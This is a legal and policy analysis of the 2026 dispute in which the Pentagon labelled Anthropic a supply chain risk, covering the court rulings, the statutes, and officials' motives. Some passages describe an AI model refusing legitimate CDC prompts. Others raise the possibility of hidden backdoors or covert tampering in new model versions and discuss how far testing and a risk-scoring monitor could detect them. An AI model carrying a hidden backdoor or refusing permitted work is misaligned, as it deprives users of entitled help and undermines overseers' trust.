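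Michael's most serious concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. He wrote that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

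Anthropic answered that it has no way to do this, because it loses all access to a model once the Pentagon deploys it. The model also does not change by itself. An update means replacing it with a newly trained model, which is then tested with prompts that imitate real tasks. The government did not contest any of this in the California case.

In a declaration on March 17, Michael had repeated the warning about interference during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger from new versions. Government lawyers later told the court that the Pentagon's "true concern" was not real-time access but that Anthropic might alter a model's behaviour before delivering it.

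That worry is harder to dismiss, because developers do shape what each new model will and won't do, testers can miss things, and nobody can fully read a large model's behaviour from its internal workings. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon could not be expected to use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it would eventually need new versions from Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and can test it first. In the California case, the government produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate, and did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found any tampering. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic.

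The claim about an approval role goes back to a meeting on December 4, 2025. According to Michael's second declaration, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could ask for exceptions to the two bans, but would have to call the company in real time to get them. Judge Lin regarded this as an offer to relax the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Amodei's public statement also disclaimed any role in military decisions. Allowing exceptions would have loosened the bans, but an officer in the middle of an operation would still have needed a company's permission for something the law allowed. The record does not support the memorandum's broader impression that Anthropic wanted to sign off on operations in general.

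Michael's complaint about a military operation was about a remark an Anthropic executive made to a contractor. He wrote that the company had questioned the use of Claude "during a time of active military operations", even though its terms clearly permitted that use, and that this had raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny, news reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and the contractor as Palantir.

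Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had assured the Pentagon before February 27 that the company had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. But news reports in Anthropic's own evidence said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's part in the operation, which seems to conflict with Amodei's public statement that it had never objected to particular operations. His statement could still have been right if the executive was asking whether Claude could do the work, but the government's record does not show what the executive said or whether the question was about ability, law or morality. Such a question might reasonably make a military customer nervous, but it is weak evidence that a supplier would sabotage its product.

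The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited the refused prompts at the CDC. This was their best evidence of a limit inside the model obstructing official work, because it had actually happened. Anthropic had told the Pentagon by email that the problem, which affected only its commercial model, was "now almost resolved". Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The CDC episode therefore supports the claim that safeguards can stop legitimate work, but it is weaker evidence of how Claude Gov would behave when used by the Pentagon, and it is not evidence that Anthropic intended to harm the government.

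In his remaining complaint, Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon while its leaders were negotiating in good faith, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic did not deny speaking publicly, but argued that limits on military AI are a public question and that the Constitution protects its right to discuss them. The Pentagon had also argued its side in public, through Hegseth's memorandum and his remarks to the press.

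In court, the government also cited a message that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on February 27, after its rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The message leaked to The Information, a technology news site. In it, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He also told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had kept its red lines. The message might help explain why officials later distrusted Amodei, but it can't explain the March 3 determinations, because The Information's article appeared on March 4 and the court found no sign that officials had seen the message earlier.

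### Cooperation after the label

On March 2, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract. He had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers and thanked Amodei for sending it quickly. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. He appears to have attached new contract language, and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time.

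The government's lawyers argued that the continuing talks showed the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's speech, since otherwise it would have stopped negotiating once the company criticised it in public. But the talks are hard to reconcile with the memorandum. A signed clause would have settled what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude, but Anthropic would have been just as able to alter a future model in secret.

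The government then began working with Anthropic on cyber defense. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, a plan to use its Mythos model to defend against cyberattacks. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. Anthropic also committed resources to protecting critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials for what the company called "productive and constructive" discussions about working together.

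According to news reports from around that time, which Anthropic gave the court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (part of the Pentagon) and NASA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks before.

A government might distrust a supplier in combat systems and still want its help finding weak points in software, where people can check the results before acting on them. The California court's injunction of March 26 had also suspended the president's order by then. Both are possible explanations, but the government submitted no evidence for these or any others. The court noted that the government had not explained why it would collaborate on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

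### The lawsuits

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review Section 4713 orders, while challenges to the Section 3252 label and the president's order went to the federal trial court in San Francisco. The main events up to late November 2026 were:

- March 9: Anthropic filed both cases.
- March 19: The Pentagon sent Anthropic the materials behind the Section 4713 decision, including Michael's memorandum. Anthropic says this was the first time it saw the factual basis for the label.
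- March 26: Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's February 27 directive and the Section 3252 label. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to change suppliers by lawful means.
- April 2: The government appealed against the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.
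- April 8: The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 label while it considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. The label continued to block contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported.
- May 19: The D.C. Circuit heard oral argument.
- June 3: Hegseth refused to reconsider the Section 4713 label. Anthropic challenged that decision in a second petition, as Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported, and the court joined the two petitions on June 24.
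- August 27: Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, set aside the Section 3252 label and granted a permanent injunction. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay.
- September 25: The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 label by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.
- October 13: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians later filed briefs in support, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.
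- November 20: The request for rehearing was still pending when Morse assessed its chances, and the Section 4713 label remained in force.

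## The powers a government can use against a supplier

A US administration can use several powers against a supplier, including the Section 4713 label that still bound Pentagon contractors in November. Some require only a letter from a contracting officer, and others require written findings that a court can examine. In general, the further a measure reaches beyond the government's own purchases, the more it needs a statute to support it. No statute supported Pete Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

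### Ending a contract and debarment

An agency can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. It needs little justification and doesn't have to accuse the supplier of anything, so a retaliatory termination can look just like an ordinary one. The supplier can sue for breach if the agency violates the contract's terms.

The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic this way. After the May hearing, Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, noted that the Pentagon had chosen the "rarely used" Section 4713 over ordinary procurement channels. But government lawyers pointed out in the California case that ending the agreement would not have removed Claude from the products other contractors sell to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that Emil Michael's memorandum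 did not mention this problem and that debarment rules already cover risky subcontractors.

Debarment makes a company ineligible for federal contracts, usually for a fixed period. The typical grounds are fraud or a serious failure to perform earlier contracts, and federal rules allow debarment only to protect the government, not to punish the company. Before debarring a company, the agency must give its reasons and consider the company's answer. The company can challenge the decision in court. Contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason. This restriction starts as soon as an official proposes debarment, so a company can lose business over a weak accusation before the agency has considered its answer.

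The subcontracting rule has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might cover an ordinary Claude subscription. Debarment, which the Pentagon didn't try, might therefore have solved only part of its problem. In the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), the technology trade group TechNet and three others argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without following the required procedure.

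### Two laws against risky suppliers

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains had exposed military computer systems to attack. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretary must then send congressional committees an explanation that discusses those measures. Pentagon regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

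Section 4713, which became law in 2018, covers information technology more broadly. It lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from that agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work. The agency head must make similar written findings about whether the action is necessary and whether milder measures are available. The D.C. Circuit explained that the agency head must also specify which kinds of purchasing action the finding permits.

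| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of supply chain risk | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it, so as to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | The risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
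| Notice | To committees of Congress; the statute does not require advance notice to the supplier | To the supplier, with a chance to respond before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if national security is urgently at stake |
| Scope | Contractors and subcontractors supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Contracts and subcontracts for information technology at the agency that acts |
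| Court | Federal trial courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the label aside on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the label on September 25 |

A supplier has 60 days from receiving notice to challenge a Section 4713 exclusion, Hickey (2026) reported in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* when Anthropic filed its petition.

The requirement for written findings is supposed to prevent misuse, but an official can meet it on paper with one sentence. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered such measures, and Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss them. The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that reorganisations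 in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the regulation still named the under secretary for intelligence.

Government lawyers called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because the missing steps could have changed the decision. An intelligence official with no part in the negotiations might have assessed Anthropic differently, and Congress might have asked questions if the letters had included more detail.

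### Whether an open usage limit can be a supply chain risk

Michael's memorandum argued that Anthropic's contract terms were themselves a supply chain risk. He wrote that the company was trying to "grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on limits stricter than the law, and that this met the definition in Section 3252.

Judge Lin held that it did not. She read the words "adversary" and "subvert" as describing someone who attacks a system covertly, and the law's history supports that reading. A 2010 Senate report described the danger as "counterfeit or malicious code" and other defects that suppliers might introduce. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law referred to sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". These descriptions do not fit a company that states its limits openly, argues for them in negotiations and offers to help the customer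 leave.

The government also argued, less directly, that Anthropic's hostile statements and its question about a military operation showed that it might later turn to sabotage. Lin thought this was too great a leap. Many suppliers of military software could try to hide something in an update, and Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that made a company an adversary, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found difficult, and the ordinary legal protections for contractors would mean little. Her ruling allows an adversary to be domestic but requires some reason to suspect a covert attack.

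Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to what a military needs from a critical supplier. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepted that courts must be able to review national security decisions, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He worried about the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, because an officer whose software won't carry out an order faces the same problem whether its developer acted from malice or conscience.

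The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found that Section 4713 covers this kind of problem. Anthropic had argued that Congress meant the law for hostile states and other bad actors. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the majority read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy, so the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA had joined the trade groups' brief for Anthropic.

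Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this question. She concluded from the same rules of interpretation, and from the law's history, that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

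The wording partly supports each side. Section 4713 uses "any person" where the older law uses "an adversary", and "manipulate" where the older law uses "subvert", which suggests that Congress wanted a broader definition. The word "maliciously" also modifies only one of the verbs in the list. But courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so a reader would naturally expect it to mean something equally hostile.

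The majority's definition covers many products. When the imaginary firm Larkfield trains its model not to explain how to grow dangerous viruses, it designs its product to decline a use, for a reason most governments would approve of. If that is enough, nearly every developer of a large language model meets the definition, because nearly all train their models to refuse some requests. The secretary would then decide which of them to exclude. An excluded supplier could still argue that its exclusion was unnecessary or unconstitutional, but the majority said that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" when a case involves national security assessments.

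The definition fits model safeguards better than usage policies, because only safeguards change what the product does. The D.C. Circuit connected the two by citing Claude's past refusals and the dispute over an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would do what the military needed. A company with a strict contract but a model that refused nothing could argue that this reasoning does not apply to it.

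Contractors have to plan around the ruling for now. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, though the label doesn't require them to go that far. The ruling may not last. Morse predicted a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed decisions favouring the executive.

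Congress could also settle the question by changing a few words. Section 3252 began as part of the defence authorization act for 2011, the annual law that sets military policy. A later act could protect suppliers who negotiate in the open by adding the word "adversary" to Section 4713 and excluding openly stated contract terms from the definition. It could instead let a defence secretary use either law against those suppliers by giving Section 3252 the broader wording of the newer Section 4713.

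### New versions of the model

Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon has already installed, so the D.C. Circuit case depended partly on the models that would replace it. Claude's restrictions come largely from training. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and also trains Claude to follow a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said the constitution contains "a set of normative principles", including respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

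The majority used these descriptions against the company. It reasoned that Anthropic's choices about what the model should and shouldn't do are trained into every new version, so Anthropic keeps influencing the product even though it never touches the machines the military runs it on.

General principles make this influence harder to predict than a list of forbidden tasks would, because a model that weighs helpfulness against harm might refuse a request that nobody at Anthropic or the Pentagon had thought of. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

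Anthropic answers that installed models are static and that the Pentagon can test each replacement before relying on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this answer for the models already in use. The testers compare the new model's responses with a baseline and with people's responses, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon can decline to install a new version that refuses too much.

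A tester can easily discover that a model openly refuses to help plan a strike by asking it to plan one. A hidden function that activates only in rare circumstances is far harder to find. Testing therefore addresses most of the D.C. Circuit majority's concern, which was about restrictions that Anthropic openly admits to, although a model could still refuse in a situation that no test anticipated. Testing is less effective against the secret tampering that Section 3252 covers, but Judge Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would attempt any.

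### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away certain interests without due process of law, which generally means notice and a chance to object. A company that claims this right because the government damaged its reputation must also show that the government took away something it had a legal right to, which lawyers call "stigma-plus". Judge Lin found that the government had officially labelled Anthropic a danger to national security and that the company had lost its right to compete for federal work on the same terms as others.

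Lin then asked whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the label took effect. Courts excuse the government from giving advance notice when delay would defeat the purpose, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money abroad before the government froze it. She saw no such urgency here. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, since the government later filed its entire record in public. Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake about whether Anthropic could access installed models, which the company could easily have corrected with advance notice.

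Lin took this rule from a decision the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put the company Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some government contracts. The appeals court held that, unless the government had a particular need to hurry, it should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered, because it had found only procedural errors. Lin set Anthropic's label aside altogether because she had also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition.

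In September, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but the agency head can delay it for an urgent national security interest. The technology trade groups had argued in TechNet's brief that the Pentagon failed to follow the law's procedure.

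The two courts differed on whether a hearing afterwards was enough. Anthropic spent three months under the label before Hegseth answered its objections. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with his decision to keep using Claude for up to six months, as Anthropic pointed out in its emergency motion. The D.C. Circuit denied that motion in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. If courts keep ruling this way, a secretary can exclude a supplier during a war before hearing its objections.

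### A ban across the whole government

Donald Trump's order to every federal agency cited no statute and followed no set procedure. A president has broad authority over executive agencies, and such an order can take effect within hours, before anyone has assessed whether the product poses a risk in routine uses such as summarising documents. It applies to every federal agency at once, but doesn't by itself bind private companies.

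Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to issue the order. Judge Lin rejected that claim, the only one of Anthropic's legal theories to fail completely. She held that the company, which had cited four procurement statutes in passing, had not shown that the president exceeded whatever authority the Constitution gives him. She did not decide that a president may always order agencies to drop a supplier.

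The order failed in court for a different reason. Federal law forbids agencies to impose sanctions that the law does not authorise, and Lin had already found that the order was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process. Government lawyers described the agencies' response as "internal IT housekeeping", but many of them had said they were following the president. Lin ruled against the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security. On this claim she ruled for five others, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that their decisions were final. The remedy applied to the agencies and not to Trump, because Anthropic had not sued him.

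A future president with the same motive could give a security reason for a ban, avoid insults and let the company respond first, which would make the ban much harder to challenge.

### The secondary boycott

Government lawyers did not defend the legality of the boycott in Hegseth's February 27 post, but they argued that the court had nothing to review. They said that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the power to order a boycott, and that only the formal label had legal effect.

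Judge Lin held that the post was a final decision that a court could set aside, because the head of the department had issued it in unqualified terms and with immediate effect. If courts could not review an order because the official had no authority to give it, nobody could challenge the orders that most clearly exceed an official's authority. She also saw that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without any statute. It has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly deny new work to a company that kept dealing with Anthropic.

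Neither supply chain statute would have supported Hegseth's order. Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a supplier's products out of national security systems, and Section 4713 lets an agency keep them out of work done for that agency. The order, read literally, also applied to a manufacturer that sells parts to the navy and uses Claude to answer its commercial customers' emails, a use that neither statute covers.

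A secondary boycott can do most of its damage without being enforced. Several law firms warned military contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration, though the partner may have been reacting to Trump's order rather than Hegseth's. For a company that depends on government work, dropping one software supplier is usually cheaper than going to court to find out how far a ban extends.

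### Compulsion and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other work. A company that wilfully refuses can face criminal penalties. The Pentagon regularly uses these orders to get equipment sooner, but using one to change a supplier's terms would be very different.

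Anthropic could have made two arguments against such an order. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were among its established terms. If the Pentagon had demanded a version of Claude without its trained refusals, the company could also have argued that it made no such product. A court might have rejected both arguments, especially the first, because a usage limit isn't obviously a term of sale the way a price is. The question didn't come up because the Pentagon chose to exclude the company instead.

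The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the government would have had to treat Claude as essential to national defence to invoke the Defense Production Act, but had to treat it as a danger to national defence to apply the label. Judge Lin took the combination as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. If they had, forcing the company to supply more software would have increased the danger, since it would have had more reason to tamper with the product and the same opportunities to do so.

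Combining compulsion with exclusion makes more sense if the danger is that Claude will refuse a task. A military might find Claude extremely useful without limits but too unreliable with them, and the more it depends on Claude, the more harm an unexpected refusal can do. It could then reasonably want either Claude without limits or no Claude at all. A government could also use the two powers at different times, forcing a supplier to keep a system running while it installs a replacement, then excluding the supplier. Trump's post took this approach, pairing the six-month phase-out with a threat of legal consequences if Anthropic did not help. He did not say what law the company would have broken.

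On this account, the threats are consistent with the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, under which the section covers a supplier that openly restricts its product. They are still hard to reconcile with the Section 3252 label or with Michael's warning about hidden backdoors.

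## Why the government acted: two courts, two answers

Pete Hegseth signed both supply chain labels on March 3, 2026, and relied on the same four-page memorandum by Emil Michael for both. But Judge Rita Lin attributed one label to Anthropic's public criticism of the government, and the D.C. Circuit attributed the other to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The courts were reviewing different measures under different laws, which explains much, but not all, of their disagreement.

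### Three explanations

The Pentagon may have feared that Claude would fail in an operation, either because of the limits in its contract and training or because Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It may instead have wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing the all-lawful-uses clause, or for criticising the Pentagon in public, which is different from supporting laws on AI. Officials could have had more than one of these motives, and Donald Trump, Hegseth and Michael may have had different ones. Still, each motive should leave different evidence.

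| | Fear of unreliable supply | Punishing the refusal | Punishing public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials record their concern before they act, probably after a fault or a bad test | Threats come when the company says no, and action comes when time runs out | Action follows critical statements, even if the company's contract position has not changed |
| Wording | Faults, tests and dependence on the product | Contract terms, vetoes and disobedience | Tone, ideology and the press |
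| Breadth | Systems where a failure would be dangerous, and the contractors who supply them | Wide enough that giving in looks cheaper | Wide and public, so that other critics notice |
| Later conduct | Officials keep the product out of sensitive work until something about it changes | Officials relent if the company signs | Officials relent if the company goes quiet, and may deal with it privately in the meantime |

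### What changed before the Pentagon acted

Neither Anthropic's two bans nor its campaigning for AI safety can have been enough to provoke a government response, because the Pentagon kept giving the company more access while the bans applied and the campaigning continued. Judge Lin described the bans as the status quo for two years. The period was shorter, since agencies first used Claude in November 2024 and the Pentagon demanded an end to the bans the following autumn, but her point still holds.

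A private refusal didn't immediately provoke the Pentagon either, since Dario Amodei and Michael argued politely by email for weeks. Government lawyers cited one of Michael's emails as a sign that the Pentagon was losing trust in Anthropic, but in it he asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon. Lin found no doubts about the company's trustworthiness and no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. This supports the view that the publicity was what angered officials.

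However, that sequence is not conclusive, because other relevant events also happened in January. The operation that Anthropic reportedly raised with Palantir took place that month, and Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the all-lawful-uses clause, which left Michael much less room to compromise. Each of the three explanations therefore has at least one event that supports it.

The D.C. Circuit's majority made a similar comparison in the passage that Reason reprinted. The Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's advocacy through 2024 and 2025, which is good evidence that it was not punishing the company for supporting AI regulation. This is weaker evidence that it was not punishing the company for criticising the Pentagon, because Anthropic had little reason to criticise the Pentagon's contract terms before the Pentagon demanded new ones.

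### The ultimatum of February 24

Hegseth's threat at the February 24 meeting is the best evidence that the government acted because of the refusal itself. His only condition for avoiding the penalties was acceptance of the all-lawful-uses clause, and the government announced similar penalties three days later.

Lin emphasised that the government acted on February 27, the day after Amodei's public statement. But that was also the day of the deadline. Hegseth had described the measures two days before the statement, so it can't have given him the idea, although weeks of earlier publicity might have.

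A fear of sabotage does not easily explain the ultimatum, because a hostile company could sign and still tamper with its next model. Government lawyers later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the danger existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the clause, although Hegseth had told the company that it could. The ultimatum makes more sense if Hegseth feared that Claude's restrictions would interfere with operations, since signing would have removed the contractual restrictions.

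His alternative threat, to use the Defense Production Act, also suggests that he wanted Claude on the Pentagon's terms, since forcing Anthropic to supply its model would not have stopped Amodei from giving interviews.

### The announcements of February 27

Trump and Hegseth both complained about the refusal in their posts, and Hegseth called it an attempt to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Neither described a task that Claude had failed or mentioned AI regulation. Hegseth also attacked the way the company talked. He accused it of arrogance, criticized its rhetoric, and referred to "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology," complaints that have little to do with whether its software works. Michael Dorf, on Dorf on Law, called such remarks "essentially admissions" that the company's expression was at least part of what annoyed the administration.

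Trump and Hegseth also accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon or the military. Lin read this as a complaint about public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Her reading fits Hegseth's post, where the phrase comes right after the remark about rhetoric. It fits Trump's less well, because he went on to say that Anthropic wanted to force its terms of service on the Pentagon.

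The label is unlikely to reflect a considered judgement about risk, because Hegseth ordered it without first asking his department whether Anthropic met the legal definition. Government lawyers argued that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal process starts, and cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted a decision made that way. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied, whereas Michael produced his memorandum in one business day.

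Lin also thought that announcing the penalties on social media before the formal process had begun made little sense except as a way to make an example of a critic. But officials could also have wanted to make an example of a company for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon was then trying to put the same clause into all its AI contracts, so it had a reason to discourage other suppliers from refusing.

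The breadth of the measures is ambiguous in the same way. Cutting Anthropic off from the Treasury and from contractors' civilian business hurt the company and warned others without making military software more reliable. It would have had those effects whichever offence the government had in mind.

### The memorandum and the talks that followed

Michael's memorandum contains the most direct evidence that Anthropic's criticism influenced the decision. His four reasons for calling the company an unacceptable risk included its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He listed the contract terms first, so Lin's conclusion that he had found a supply chain risk "principally" because of the publicity overstates its role. Still, the legal test requires only that speech was a substantial factor, not the main one.

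Michael's friendly email of March 4 is easiest to explain if the label was partly a bargaining tool. An official who wants a signature has good reason to keep negotiating after applying pressure. Lin did not accept that the talks ruled out retaliation for speech, because she saw officials negotiating in private, and expecting to succeed, while publicly punishing public criticism. She thought it plausible that the government would have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over. That is possible, but it may simply be that Michael, who ran the talks, and Hegseth, who set the deadline, wanted somewhat different things.

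On this evidence, the refusal probably triggered the measures, and irritation at Anthropic's publicity probably made them harsher and more public. Concern about reliability may well explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of military systems, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it. It is hard to say how much the criticism added, because the obvious evidence would be private messages in which Trump and Hegseth discussed what to do, and Lin's ruling cites none.

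### Judge Lin's reasoning

Lin found that protected speech was a substantial factor in the government's decision, based on the posts, the memorandum and the timing, and called the references to Anthropic's public stance "direct evidence" of this. The government could still have won by showing that it would have made the same decision without that speech.

The government's lawyers claimed that if Anthropic had refused the clause and said nothing in public, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk". Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the lawyers appeared to concede that signing the clause would not have removed the risk, so the refusal alone could not explain the measures. Second, the Pentagon had long accepted the same limits, and there was no record that it distrusted Anthropic before the dispute became public.

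Her point about the concession is weaker than it looks. Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence of what he was thinking in February than a brief lawyers wrote months later, and he had made the penalties depend on the refusal. But the lawyers' claim was narrow. If Anthropic had refused silently, Michael might have assessed the same risk, but Trump might not have banned the company from every agency and Hegseth might not have told contractors to shun it. The government had to justify those measures as well as the assessment. It also had the burden of proof at this stage, so Anthropic could win even if the evidence was evenly balanced.

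Lin reached her conclusion without a trial. Parloff, who covered the hearing for the legal site Lawfare, noted that both sides considered the written record sufficient for a final decision. She inferred the officials' motives from documents, sworn statements and timing, without hearing Hegseth or Michael cross-examined. A judge can rule this way only if no reasonable factfinder could see the important facts differently. That standard is hard to meet when the question is motive, and an appeals court might think a reasonable person could conclude from the ultimatum that the officials acted only because of the refusal.

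She also denied the government the extra latitude it has as a customer, partly because the measures were meant as a public example to deter other AI companies and defence contractors. A government that tries to influence the behaviour of a whole industry is using its power as a sovereign, and cannot claim the freedom of an ordinary buyer.

Lin then applied the more lenient customer's test anyway, and the government lost under that too. The test required a legitimate interest that outweighed Anthropic's right to speak. She found that the measures far exceeded what a hypothetical risk of tampering could justify, and that officials' dealings with Anthropic contradicted their stated fear. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, though Lin thought the answer was obvious.

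### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

In April, long before its final decision, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label and called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, in an order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, was one of the three judges who issued that order.

In September the majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. It attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, and specifically ruled out the company's support for more regulation as the reason. The ultimatum and the Pentagon's inaction in 2024 and 2025 support that finding well.

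But the finding is narrower than it first appears. Lin had found retaliation for criticizing the Pentagon's position on military AI. Supporting regulation is different, and a company could testify for a bill safely but be punished for telling reporters that its largest customer wants something dangerous. Anthropic's framing may have contributed to the result. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic's emergency motion alleged retaliation for refusing to remove safety limits from Claude. The majority thought nearly the same thing had happened, and a refusal may not count as speech.

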